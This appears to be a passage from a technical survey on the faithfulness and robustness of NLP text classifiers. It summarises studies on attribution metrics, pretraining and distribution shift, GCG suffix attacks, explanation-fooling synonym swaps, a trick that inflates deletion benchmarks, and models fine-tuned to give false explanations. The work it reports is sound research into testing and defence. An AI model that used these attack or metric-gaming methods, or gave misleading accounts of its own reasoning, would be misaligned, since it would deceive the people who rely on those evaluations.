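|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0 |
| top word | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| top two words | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With K = 2, AOPC is (0.25 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.25. The divisor is 3 because the average includes the row with no words removed. Some papers divide by K instead, which would give 0.375. Papers also remove different numbers of words. Yoo and Qi remove up to ten, while DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. AOPC figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

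*ERASER* directly compares plausibility and faithfulness. LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention weights on all seven datasets, but attention agreed better with the human markings on five of them. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Agreement with the human markings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.417 for attention and 0.280 for LIME. By this test, choosing the method that looks more sensible to people would often mean choosing the less faithful one.

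### Why deletion scores can mislead

Deleting words produces texts unlike anything in the training data, such as "A film, though the are". If the model's confidence then falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that, for a given trained model, the deletion certainly caused the fall, but the size of the fall may have little to do with what the model learned. For example, if a BERT model is fine-tuned to classify single words as positive or negative, replacing the only word with a mask symbol leaves an input that never occurred in fine-tuning. The output for that input depends largely on chance factors such as the random seed, yet every explanation of this model compares its normal output with that arbitrary one.

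Hase and colleagues propose making shortened texts familiar to the classifier by adding a second copy of each text to its training batch, with 5% to 50% of the words kept and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, a small but direct trade-off for making explanations easier to check. Because the method changes the classifier, it cannot help someone who has to judge a model already in use.

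Another option is to replace words instead of removing them. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) presents FRED, a method that can swap a word for a random one with the same part of speech and, where the word expresses sentiment, the opposite sentiment. The altered texts look more normal than texts with words missing. But swapping "great" for "awful" removes the old evidence and adds new evidence, so the fall in confidence probably exaggerates how much "great" contributed.

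Deletion scores also depend on how confident the classifier is to begin with. If two classifiers start at 0.95 and 0.60 and both drop to 0.50 when the informative words are deleted, the first loses 0.45 and the second loses 0.10, even if both explanations picked the right words.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the number of words a model uses also affects an explanation's score. It compares two linear models with four inputs, all set to 1. One has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Each weight is the true importance of its input, so both models can be explained perfectly. Removing the inputs from most to least important lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model's explanation scores higher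 only because that model relies on fewer inputs.

The same thing happens with real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa fine-tuned on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT fine-tuned on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare AOPC across models. Yoo and Qi also make such a comparison, and take RoBERTa's lower AOPC as a hint that it may be less interpretable than BERT. Even two models with the same architecture can have different limits, so the problem also affects comparisons of a model before and after training against attacks.

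Their remedy is to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion, so longer texts need an approximate search, which took about ten minutes per text at BERT's maximum length of 512 tokens. Rescaling often changed which model looked most faithful but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model. On AG News, a dataset of news articles labelled by topic, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness scores before and after rescaling was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. AOPC without rescaling is therefore reasonably safe for choosing between LIME and integrated gradients on one classifier, but not for choosing between classifiers.

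Some differences between models remain after the correction. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT fine-tuned on IMDB and 0.44 for the RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that this RoBERTa combines words in ways that violate the methods' simplifying assumptions, but they have not tested this.

Deletion scores can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) does this with a program that recognises shortened texts and treats them differently from complete ones. On a dataset about medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 while the model's F1 stayed at 58.2. Even randomly assigned word scores rose from 0.05 to 0.65, above the 0.16 that LIME achieved without the trick. A high score from a vendor who controls the model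 is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are faithful.

### Two randomization tests

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested explanations by altering the classifier. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and distilled versions of both on four datasets, producing sixteen classifiers. They then trained each one again with different random starting weights in the layers above the pretrained encoder. When both versions give a text the same label, a user would expect their explanations to rank the same words as most important. In a second test, they compared the explanations for each trained classifier with those for a copy whose upper layers had random weights. These explanations should differ, because the copy's upper layers have learned nothing about the task.

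The score for each pair of explanations compares the top 25% of words from each. It is the number of words on both lists divided by the number of distinct words across the two. For example, two five-word lists with four words in common score 4/6, or 67%. The table gives averages over the sixteen classifiers.

| Attribution method | Overlap, two trained versions | Overlap, trained and random |
|---|---|---|
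| Gradient at the original text | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only SHAP clearly distinguishes the trained classifier from the random one. The overlap between trained versions also varies with the encoder. For integrated gradients, it averaged about 74% with DistilBERT and 40% with RoBERTa, so retraining a RoBERTa classifier replaces a little over four in ten of the words a user sees highlighted.

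Zafar and colleagues also counted how many words they had to drop, in order of importance, before the label changed. Even on the random copies, all four attribution methods needed fewer deletions than a random order, and SHAP needed almost half as many as the random order for BERT on SST-2. An attribution method can therefore get a good deletion score even when the classifier's upper layers never learned the task.

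These results do not prove that the explanations are wrong. Reviews often contain several words that suggest the same label, so two classifiers may reach that label by relying on different words, and accurate explanations would then differ. In the second test, the random copy keeps the trained classifier's encoder, which holds most of the weights, so some overlap is expected. The scores for the three gradient methods also do not show whether a word counted for or against the label. SHAP's scores do, which may account for part of its lower overlap with the random copy.

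Scoring whole sentences rather than individual words may give more consistent results. In *More Than Words* (2021), Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues found that sentence-level explanations did better on both tests, and that people labelled texts more accurately when important sentences were highlighted than when important words were. For a BERT trained on IMDB, the trained and random versions shared no top sentences in almost half of the cases. Part of that improvement may be due to the short lists being compared, since the top quarter of an eight-sentence review is only two sentences, and two lists that short can easily have no overlap.

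### Attacks on explanations

An attacker can also target the explanation while keeping the label the same. For example, someone might want a biased loan classifier to appear to rely on income. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduces TextExplanationFooler, which works much like TextFooler. It ranks words by how much masking each one changes the attribution scores. It then tries up to 15 synonyms for each word in turn, rejects any that change the label, and keeps the one that moves the scores furthest from the original.

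In one of their examples, the classifier's confidence that a text was world news fell from 0.99 to 0.97, while the correlation between the old and new integrated-gradients scores was −0.07. A correlation of 1 means the pattern of scores did not change, and 0 means the two sets are unrelated. In a film review, changing "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage" reduced the correlation to 0.18.

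The program lowered the correlation much more than random synonym swaps did on all five datasets and six architectures. For gradient-based explanations, no architecture was significantly more resistant than the others. Alterations built for one model and explanation method also affected others, though less strongly. An attacker can prepare a list of common swaps in advance and apply it without querying the target.

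Some of these alterations are questionable. The world-news example replaces "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which changes who the story is about, and the prepared list for film reviews turns "movie" into "cinematographic". If the meaning has changed, perhaps the explanation should change too. Ivankay and colleagues conclude that the explanations lack faithfulness, but their experiment measures stability. A classifier can rely on different words and still reach the same label with the same confidence, so showing that an explanation is unfaithful requires knowing what the classifier used.

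### Testing explanations against a known rule

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, created models whose correct explanations are largely known. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small decoder from Google, to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten named fields, such as the brand, colour and horsepower of a car. Each model learned a different decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A third of the models also learned to explain their answers truthfully, a third learned to give false explanations that named irrelevant fields, and a third were not trained to explain their answers.

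For each fine-tuned model, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one interpretability method, and had to work out the rule. GPT-4.1 then used the proposed rule to predict the model's answers on 90 more inputs. Accuracy is the share of these predictions that matched the model's actual answers. Field F1 measures how well the fields in the proposed rule match those in the true rule.

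| Help beyond the ten examples | Accuracy, no explanation training | Accuracy, truthful training | Accuracy, false training | Field F1, no explanation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
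| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

RelP, or relevance patching, passes importance scores back through the network using modified gradient rules. The last three methods are meant to interpret the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder splits this activity into many simpler features, the logit lens translates intermediate layers into vocabulary words, and circuit tracing maps how features influence one another. None of the three reliably gave better results than the ten examples alone. Asking the model to explain itself worked best when it had learned to be truthful and worst when it had learned to mislead.

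The gains in accuracy from RelP are modest. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 points, and a simple program given only the ten examples and the fact that the rule was a decision tree scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions. The 16.8-point gain in field F1 is stronger evidence, and suggests that RelP often identified the right fields but that the exact thresholds remained hard to recover from so few examples.

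Zhong and colleagues also examined the scores directly in 80 of the car models. After controlling for a field's identity and value, whether the field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores from RelP, 19% from the plain gradient and 2% from the logit lens. The field's identity accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores. Those scores mostly reflected which fields were in the input, regardless of whether the model used them to decide.

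The plain gradient did badly on the randomization tests but was useful here. An explanation may change little when a trained classifier is partly randomized and still contain some information about the rule. *Pando* also suits gradients, because each piece of evidence sits in a separate, named field. In a film review, the evidence may lie in a negation, a comparison or the tone of a whole paragraph, and there is no list of relevant fields to check the scores against.

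## Choosing a pretrained model: whether more pretraining gives more robust classifiers

Before BERT, most text classifiers learned a task almost entirely from its labelled examples, with some help from ready-made word vectors. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared these older models with BERT and its relatives on text unlike the labelled examples. The pretrained models were clearly more robust, but the comparison did not show why, or whether more pretraining would help further.

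### Thirteen models on seven datasets

The simplest of the older designs was a bag of words, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. The others started from word2vec or GloVe, published sets of vectors that give a word the same numbers in every context. Some averaged the vectors. Others fed them to a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, or to an LSTM, which processes the text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The pretrained models were BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa Large, ALBERT and DistilBERT.

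The distribution shifts came from splitting datasets by source or pairing similar datasets. In one test, classifiers trained on full-length IMDB reviews by ordinary viewers had to label single sentences from SST-2, written by professional critics.

| Model, trained on IMDB | Accuracy on IMDB (%) | Accuracy on SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 89.9 | 63.7 |
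| Convolutional network with word2vec | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 94.3 | 91.0 |

The convolutional network and BERT Base are less than a point apart on IMDB, but BERT is 4.6 points ahead on SST-2. Higher clean accuracy therefore does not fully explain BERT's advantage on unfamiliar text.

The best-known result comes from a different task, scoring how similar two sentences are in meaning. Models are judged by how well their scores correlate with human scores, where 100 is perfect. After training on image captions, an LSTM with word2vec scored 75.7 on other image captions and 38.3 on descriptions of videos. The paper describes this as a decline of over 35%, but the score fell by 37 points, or about half. RoBERTa went from 94.2 to 94.3 on the same shift, but it fell by 2.9, 4.6 and 15.8 points in the other three similarity tests. The largest drop came when it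 was trained on news headlines and tested on sentences from news articles. On that test the LSTM's score fell to −1.9, which is almost no correlation.

The models differed much less in robustness under milder shifts. When the classifiers were trained on reviews of American restaurants and tested on reviews of Japanese ones, the accuracy of an LSTM with GloVe went from 88.0% to 87.8%, and RoBERTa's went from 93.0% to 93.4%. For a shift like this, pretraining improves accuracy but adds hardly any robustness. Pretrained models were also not robust to every shift. On Amazon reviews, BERT Base performed well when moved between men's and women's clothing, but poorly when moved from baby clothing to music.

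### Flagging unfamiliar text

A classifier that cannot label an unfamiliar text correctly may still be safe to use if its confidence is low, because the operator can send doubtful texts to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and tested whether their confidence could be used to detect texts from five other sources, including newsgroup posts and image captions. For each source, they set the confidence threshold so that it flagged 95% of the unfamiliar texts, then counted how many film-review sentences it flagged by mistake. Flagging at random would give a false-alarm rate of 95%.

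| Model | Average false-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|
| LSTM with word2vec | 92.2 |
| Bag of words | 88.4 |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 63.1 |
| RoBERTa Large | 43.0 |
| DistilBERT | 42.5 |
| BERT Base | 33.0 |
| BERT Large | 30.5 |

Pretraining helps a great deal here, but even the best model would flag almost a third of ordinary texts for human review. RoBERTa, the most accurate model on most of the distribution shifts, does worse than either BERT model. Its false-alarm rate on image captions was 61%, compared with 22% for BERT Base.

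The ranking depends on the threshold. On a second measure, the chance that an unfamiliar text gets lower confidence than an ordinary one, RoBERTa scored 88.7% and BERT Large 88.4%. RoBERTa's weakness is probably that it labels a minority of unfamiliar texts with high confidence, which matters only to an operator who needs to catch nearly all unfamiliar texts.

### Size, distillation and amount of text

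Larger models did not have smaller accuracy gaps. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB, BERT Base lost 4.4 points and BERT Large lost 5.3. This gives some reason to doubt that size adds robustness, but it doesn't favor the smaller model, because BERT Large was still slightly more accurate on IMDB, at 88.3% against 87.5%.

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, compared models more fairly, at the same clean accuracy, by fine-tuning each one on training sets of many different sizes. Among five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 24, the larger ones were more robust on average in sentiment analysis. Size made almost no difference in question answering or in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. But even in sentiment analysis, larger models were less robust at the same clean accuracy when trained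 on the single sentences of SST-2 and tested on whole IMDB reviews, because their extra capacity improved their scores on short texts but not on long ones.

Distillation, the method behind DistilBERT, can reduce robustness, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. On a reading task, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points when the articles changed from CNN to the Daily Mail, while BERT Base lost 6.6. But in eleven of their twelve shifts between types of restaurant, DistilBERT matched or beat BERT Base on the unfamiliar reviews. If a builder needs a small model, it is worth testing on the expected shift rather than assuming it is fragile. It may also have an advantage in interpretability, since DistilBERT's word rankings were much more repeatable than RoBERTa's when Zafar and colleagues retrained the models.

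The amount of pretraining text cannot explain BERT's advantage over the older designs. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, GloVe's vectors come from about 840 billion tokens, while BERT's pretraining used only about 3 billion. GloVe's pretraining produces only one fixed vector per word, so a classifier that uses them must learn how to combine words into a meaning from the labelled examples. BERT's pretraining also trains the layers that combine the words.

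More pretraining text seems to improve robustness when the model design stays the same. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. At equal clean accuracy, the models with more pretraining were more robust on average in inference and sentiment analysis, but not in question answering. However, the largest of these corpora is less than a third the size of BERT's, so the experiment gives little evidence about the step from BERT to RoBERTa, or from RoBERTa to recent models trained on trillions of tokens.

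### Whether varied text helps

Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded that more diverse pretraining text can improve robustness, because RoBERTa did better than BERT Large. But RoBERTa differs from BERT in several other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity. Some newer experiments come closer to changing only the text.

*BERnaT* (Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, 2025) pretrains RoBERTa-style encoders on Basque text from two corpora. One has 1.2 billion words of standard Basque, mostly news, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. The other has about 209 million words of social media posts and old books, many of them in dialect. The table gives average scores for the largest models, which have 355 million parameters.

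| Pretraining text | Tasks in standard Basque | Tasks in non-standard Basque | Inference in dialect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.8 | 73.1 | 74.1 |
| Non-standard | 74.5 | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| Both | 77.9 | 73.8 | 72.8 |

Adding non-standard text improved both averages, including the one on standard text, but the gain depended on model size. With 124 million parameters, the combined corpus made almost no difference, and with 51 million it lowered the average on standard tasks from 74.1 to 73.6.

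These averages are weaker evidence about distribution shift than they look, because most of the non-standard tasks also had non-standard training examples, so the classifier had already seen that kind of text in fine-tuning. The dialect test is better evidence, because the models learned inference from translated examples and were then tested on three spoken varieties of Basque. The model pretrained only on standard text scored highest on this test. It beat the combined model by about 11 sentence pairs out of 894, which is too few to show that more varied pretraining text does harm, but there is no sign that it helps.

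Each corpus also had its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into vocabulary pieces. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) reports that when a tokenizer is built from different text than the model is pretrained on, the choice of text for the tokenizer seems to matter more for tasks that require robustness to language variation. So part of any effect of diverse text may come from the vocabulary rather than from what the network learned.

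Two French studies suggest that the choice of pretraining corpus has little effect on clean accuracy. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) pretrained the same ModernBERT design on two corpora, one of 275 billion tokens and a filtered one of a trillion. Both models trained on a trillion tokens in total, so the first made more than three passes over its corpus. They scored 95.2% and 95.0% on classifying product reviews, and 83.3% and 83.7% on natural language inference. Changing the design had a larger effect. On the smaller corpus, a RoBERTa-style model scored 81.8% on inference and a DeBERTaV3 model 84.8%.

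Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026), in *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, cut the corpus down instead. They measured diversity by entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of all words in the corpus that are word i. H is high when a corpus contains many different words and none dominates. Their program goes through the sentences, finds a batch that would each raise H, adds the one that raises it most, and repeats. With the same amount of computing, models pretrained on up to 94% less text performed as well as before. Random samples of the same size did so too, which suggests that much of the original corpus was redundant. Diverse samples did better on some tasks when the team trained only the classification head and left the pretrained network as it was, by up to 10 points. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to hide much of that difference.

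Neither French study attacked its classifiers or tested them under a deliberate distribution shift. Models with equal clean scores can differ in robustness, as the convolutional network and BERT Base did on IMDB.

Very long pretraining may make models harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) finds that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights, including those made by fine-tuning, as the number of pretraining tokens grows. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) similarly reports that longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable for BERT models saved at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. Both results concern changes to the weights, so they do not show that these classifiers are easier to fool with altered text.

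### Learning from a few counterexamples

A classifier can score well by using a shortcut that works on most of its training data. In MNLI, a large inference dataset, a second sentence that repeats words from the first usually follows from it. A classifier that relies on word overlap would wrongly conclude that "The judge left" follows from "The lawyer who met the judge left". HANS is a test set of such cases. PAWS tests for the same shortcut in judging whether two questions are paraphrases, with pairs like "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris".

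In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on MNLI and on QQP, a set of question pairs, and tested them on both kinds of trap. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
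| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining, a larger model and more pretraining text all raise accuracy on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples also rises, so there is no trade-off between the two. On PAWS, every model does worse than a coin flip, and pretraining lowers BERT Base's score.

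Tu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the labelled data. MNLI's 393,000 training examples include 727 in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. These examples contradict the shortcut, and pretrained models may be better at learning from so few cases. To test this, the group removed increasing numbers of the examples that most strongly contradicted the shortcut and fine-tuned the models again. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause this drop. RoBERTa Large did slightly better than the rest, but none of the models learned the right rule without examples of it.

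QQP contains only 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind among 364,000 pairs, and these are also harder to learn from than the HANS kind. Models fine-tuned directly on HANS all soon reached 100% accuracy, but on PAWS they struggled to reach 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and the order of two words can determine whether a PAWS pair is a paraphrase.

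Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, found a similar pattern in a more controlled setting. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and also included the public RoBERTa Base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then trained each model to classify sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a". To see which rule each model had adopted, they tested it on new sentences where the two rules gave different labels.

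Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rule when it was the only one available, but they followed the superficial rule when both fitted the training data. Only the public RoBERTa followed the grammatical rule with any regularity. When up to 1% of the training examples contradicted the superficial rule, models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these examples to switch to the grammatical one, as Tu and colleagues' account predicts. The public model's pretraining text also came from more kinds of source, so its lead may not be due to quantity alone.

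The labelled data can matter as much as the choice of pretrained model. Tu and colleagues raised BERT Base's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% by training it on QQP together with several related datasets, a larger gain than they got by switching to RoBERTa Base. Accuracy on QQP also rose slightly. Most of the gain on PAWS disappeared when they removed the counterexamples from QQP. The length of fine-tuning also matters. BERT Base scored 62.5% on HANS after up to 20 passes over the data, whereas earlier work with the same model had reported 53.8%.

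### Wrong labels in the training data

In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that pretrained models are less robust than older models when the data are noisy, meaning that some training labels are wrong. They flipped between 0% and 90% of the labels in SST-2 and IMDB, trained ten models, and tested them on clean examples.

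Their measure of robustness divides each change in the share of flipped labels by the resulting change in accuracy, then averages the results. It rewards a model whose accuracy stays flat, however low it is. The breakdown by model shows the effect:

| Model | Accuracy, no labels flipped (%) | Accuracy, 30% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word2vec vectors | 80.8 | 80.5 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 86.3 | 82.9 |
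| BERT Base | 91.4 | 80.4 |
| BERT Large | 93.7 | 88.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 94.9 | 88.7 |

For the first step, the ratio is about 130 for the sum of word vectors and about 5 for RoBERTa, yet RoBERTa is 8 points more accurate when almost a third of its labels are wrong. A classifier that always guessed would score even better on this measure because its accuracy would never change.

BERT Base is an exception, because it starts 5 points above the LSTM and ends below it. The paper's summary table makes this look like a general weakness of pretrained models, because the 80.4% it lists for the whole group at 30% flipped labels is BERT Base's score, which is well below those of the two larger models. The experiment does show that pretrained models can lose more accuracy than simple ones when labels are wrong, but it gives no reason to choose an older model over BERT Large or RoBERTa Large. It also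 didn't test robustness to attacks or unfamiliar text, since the test examples were ordinary reviews.

### Model size under attack

The Pythia suite allows a clean test of model size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers, along with Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained each model for three passes over 20,000 labelled examples, with no training against attacks.

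The main attack, GCG, is a white-box method that adds ten tokens to the end of a text. It starts with arbitrary tokens and uses the gradient to list single-token replacements that should raise the loss. It then tries a batch of them, keeps the best, and repeats. The added text is usually gibberish, so a reader would still give the text its original label. Attack strength differed between tasks, so success rates can be compared across model sizes but not across tasks.

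Size had a different effect on each of three tasks with Pythia:

- On IMDB, the median attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. Since the largest model labelled at least 95.5% of unaltered reviews correctly, its after-attack accuracy was above 76%.
- On spam detection, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters, a 54-fold increase, made the attack succeed more often.
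- On WordLength, an artificial task of judging which of two words is longer, size brought no robustness at all, although the lowest clean accuracy in repeated runs rose from 87.6% for the smallest model to 96.0% for the largest.

On spam, even the smallest model was 98% accurate, so clean accuracy gave no warning of how the models would behave under attack.

Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and on judging which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful. They were not more robust on spam, and there was no clear trend on judging which conversation is more helpful. Robustness differed less between sizes than it did with Pythia, partly because the largest Qwen2.5 model tested was only 28 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 1,500 times for Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous pretraining corpus, much of it written by other models,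 also narrowed the differences. They did not test this, and the two families differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether the corpus was responsible.

A larger model takes more computing power to attack, since every step of the search requires running it. Attacks on larger Pythia models usually needed more steps as well, but attacks on Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number at every size. In both families, the success rate rose steadily as the attacker used more computing power. A larger model can therefore stop an attacker with little computing power, but it is not a dependable defence against one with enough to keep searching.

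### Matching the model to the threat

If the main risk is text from a new source, a model with more and broader pretraining is a sensible default. It is likely to be more accurate on familiar text too, so its main drawback is that it needs more computing power. The advantage varies so much between tasks that testing models on a few hundred labelled examples from the new source is a better guide than any published ranking. If the new text differs only slightly from the fine-tuning data, a small model may do just as well.

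If the training data may contain a shortcut, the first thing to check is whether the labelled set includes examples that contradict it. A stronger pretrained model makes better use of such examples but cannot make up for their absence. When labels are unreliable, the larger pretrained models are still the most accurate choice, though BERT Base's drop in accuracy suggests testing a smaller model before relying on it.

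Neither size nor clean accuracy is a safe basis for choosing a model that will face deliberate attacks. The value of more pretraining text is even harder to judge, because none of these experiments varied only the pretraining text and then attacked the resulting classifiers. An operator who expects attacks has to test each candidate against them on the task it will perform.

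## Why no off-the-shelf model withstands every kind of attack

An off-the-shelf model is a published model that people use as it is, without training it against attacks. It may handle one kind of altered text well and another badly, because different alterations exploit different weaknesses. Researchers have not yet found a model that resists every kind of alteration.

### Four weaknesses and the attacks that use them

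Typos can mislead a classifier by changing how words are tokenized. A misspelt word is usually missing from the model's vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments that rarely occurred together in pretraining. A human reader easily recognizes the intended word, but the classifier has to infer its meaning from the fragments. In an example from Asthana and colleagues, a classifier labelled "the acting is amateurish" negative with 64% confidence and "the acting is amateirish" positive with 82% confidence.

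Synonym swaps use correctly spelt words and exploit the way models treat near-synonyms differently. In an AdvGLUE example from Wang and colleagues, TextFooler changed "chest" to "torso" in a question about losing fat. The target models had correctly classified this question and a second one as different, but after the swap they classified them as duplicates.

Distracting text attacks add words without changing the original ones, and exploit shallow cues such as how many words two sentences share. Another AdvGLUE example adds the meaningless phrase "and true is true" to the sentence "Bacteria is winning the war against antibiotics". With this addition, the models no longer classified the sentence as following from a passage that supports it.

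Paraphrases and changes of syntax exploit a model's reliance on familiar phrasing. One rule-based program took a remark that the video game is more fun than the film and rewrote it to begin "There exists a lot more fun than the film", which changed the predicted label from negative to positive. The rewritten sentence is barely English, a common problem with automatic rewriting.

Fixing one of these weaknesses can leave the others unchanged. A spelling checker would restore "amateurish" but would not correct "torso". A model that gave all synonyms the same vector could still fail when a sentence is added. Reordering words has no effect on a bag-of-words classifier, but a single typo removes a word from its count. Ignoring word order also makes the classifier less accurate, because it cannot tell "good, but not funny" from "funny, but not good".

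### Four models under random noise

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, applied fourteen kinds of random change to the test texts of five tasks. This is a milder test than an attack because the changes were random rather than chosen to do the most harm. They compared BERT Large, RoBERTa Large, XLNet and ELMo. XLNet is as large as BERT Large but is pretrained to predict words in many different orders. ELMo is an older design that builds each word's vector from its characters and reads the text with LSTMs.

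The table gives the points each model lost on TREC, where the task is to sort questions into 50 types.

| Change to the question | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character inserted | 13.0 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 4.4 |
| Common misspelling | 32.0 | 32.6 | 30.5 | 22.9 |
| Synonyms | 24.7 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 9.7 |
| Words reordered | 15.9 | 14.6 | 8.9 | 21.9 |
| Average of seven word-level changes | 8.8 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 7.3 |

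The four models are almost equally robust on average (last row), but BERT loses the most to synonyms, ELMo loses the most to reordering, and the three larger models lose about three times as much as ELMo to an inserted character. ELMo was 8 points behind RoBERTa on unaltered questions but slightly ahead with one character inserted, at 80.4 against 79.2, so its smaller loss from this attack is not just a result of starting from a lower score.

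On all five tasks, XLNet lost the least performance to word reordering, and ELMo had the smallest average loss from character changes. BERT's weakness to synonyms and ELMo's to reordering appeared on only three tasks. Moradi and Samwald suggest that ELMo benefits from reading characters and XLNet from seeing words in many orders during pretraining. Both explanations are plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not separate the causes.

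The reported losses from reordering words may also be too high. In a user study, people judged texts altered by word deletion, synonym replacement, negation or word reordering. Only 39% of these texts still made sense and deserved their original label. Moradi and Samwald checked the first three kinds by hand before testing the models, but not the reordered texts.

### AdvGLUE scores by kind of attack

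AdvGLUE makes a similar comparison using real attacks. Wang and colleagues tested six models that had no special training, including T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder. The last two columns of the table come from examples that people wrote or built from templates. "Negation and time" includes sentences such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying". In one arithmetic example, the model has to decide whether a job that takes 3 hours takes less than 6. All figures are percentages.

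| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Synonyms | Typos | Syntax | Distraction | Negation and time | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 32.0 | 44.9 | 24.2 | 16.3 | 23.2 |
| ELECTRA Large | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 43.5 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| RoBERTa Large | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 50.5 | 41.9 | 37.8 | 28.4 |
| T5 Large | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 67.9 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 69.0 | 23.2 |
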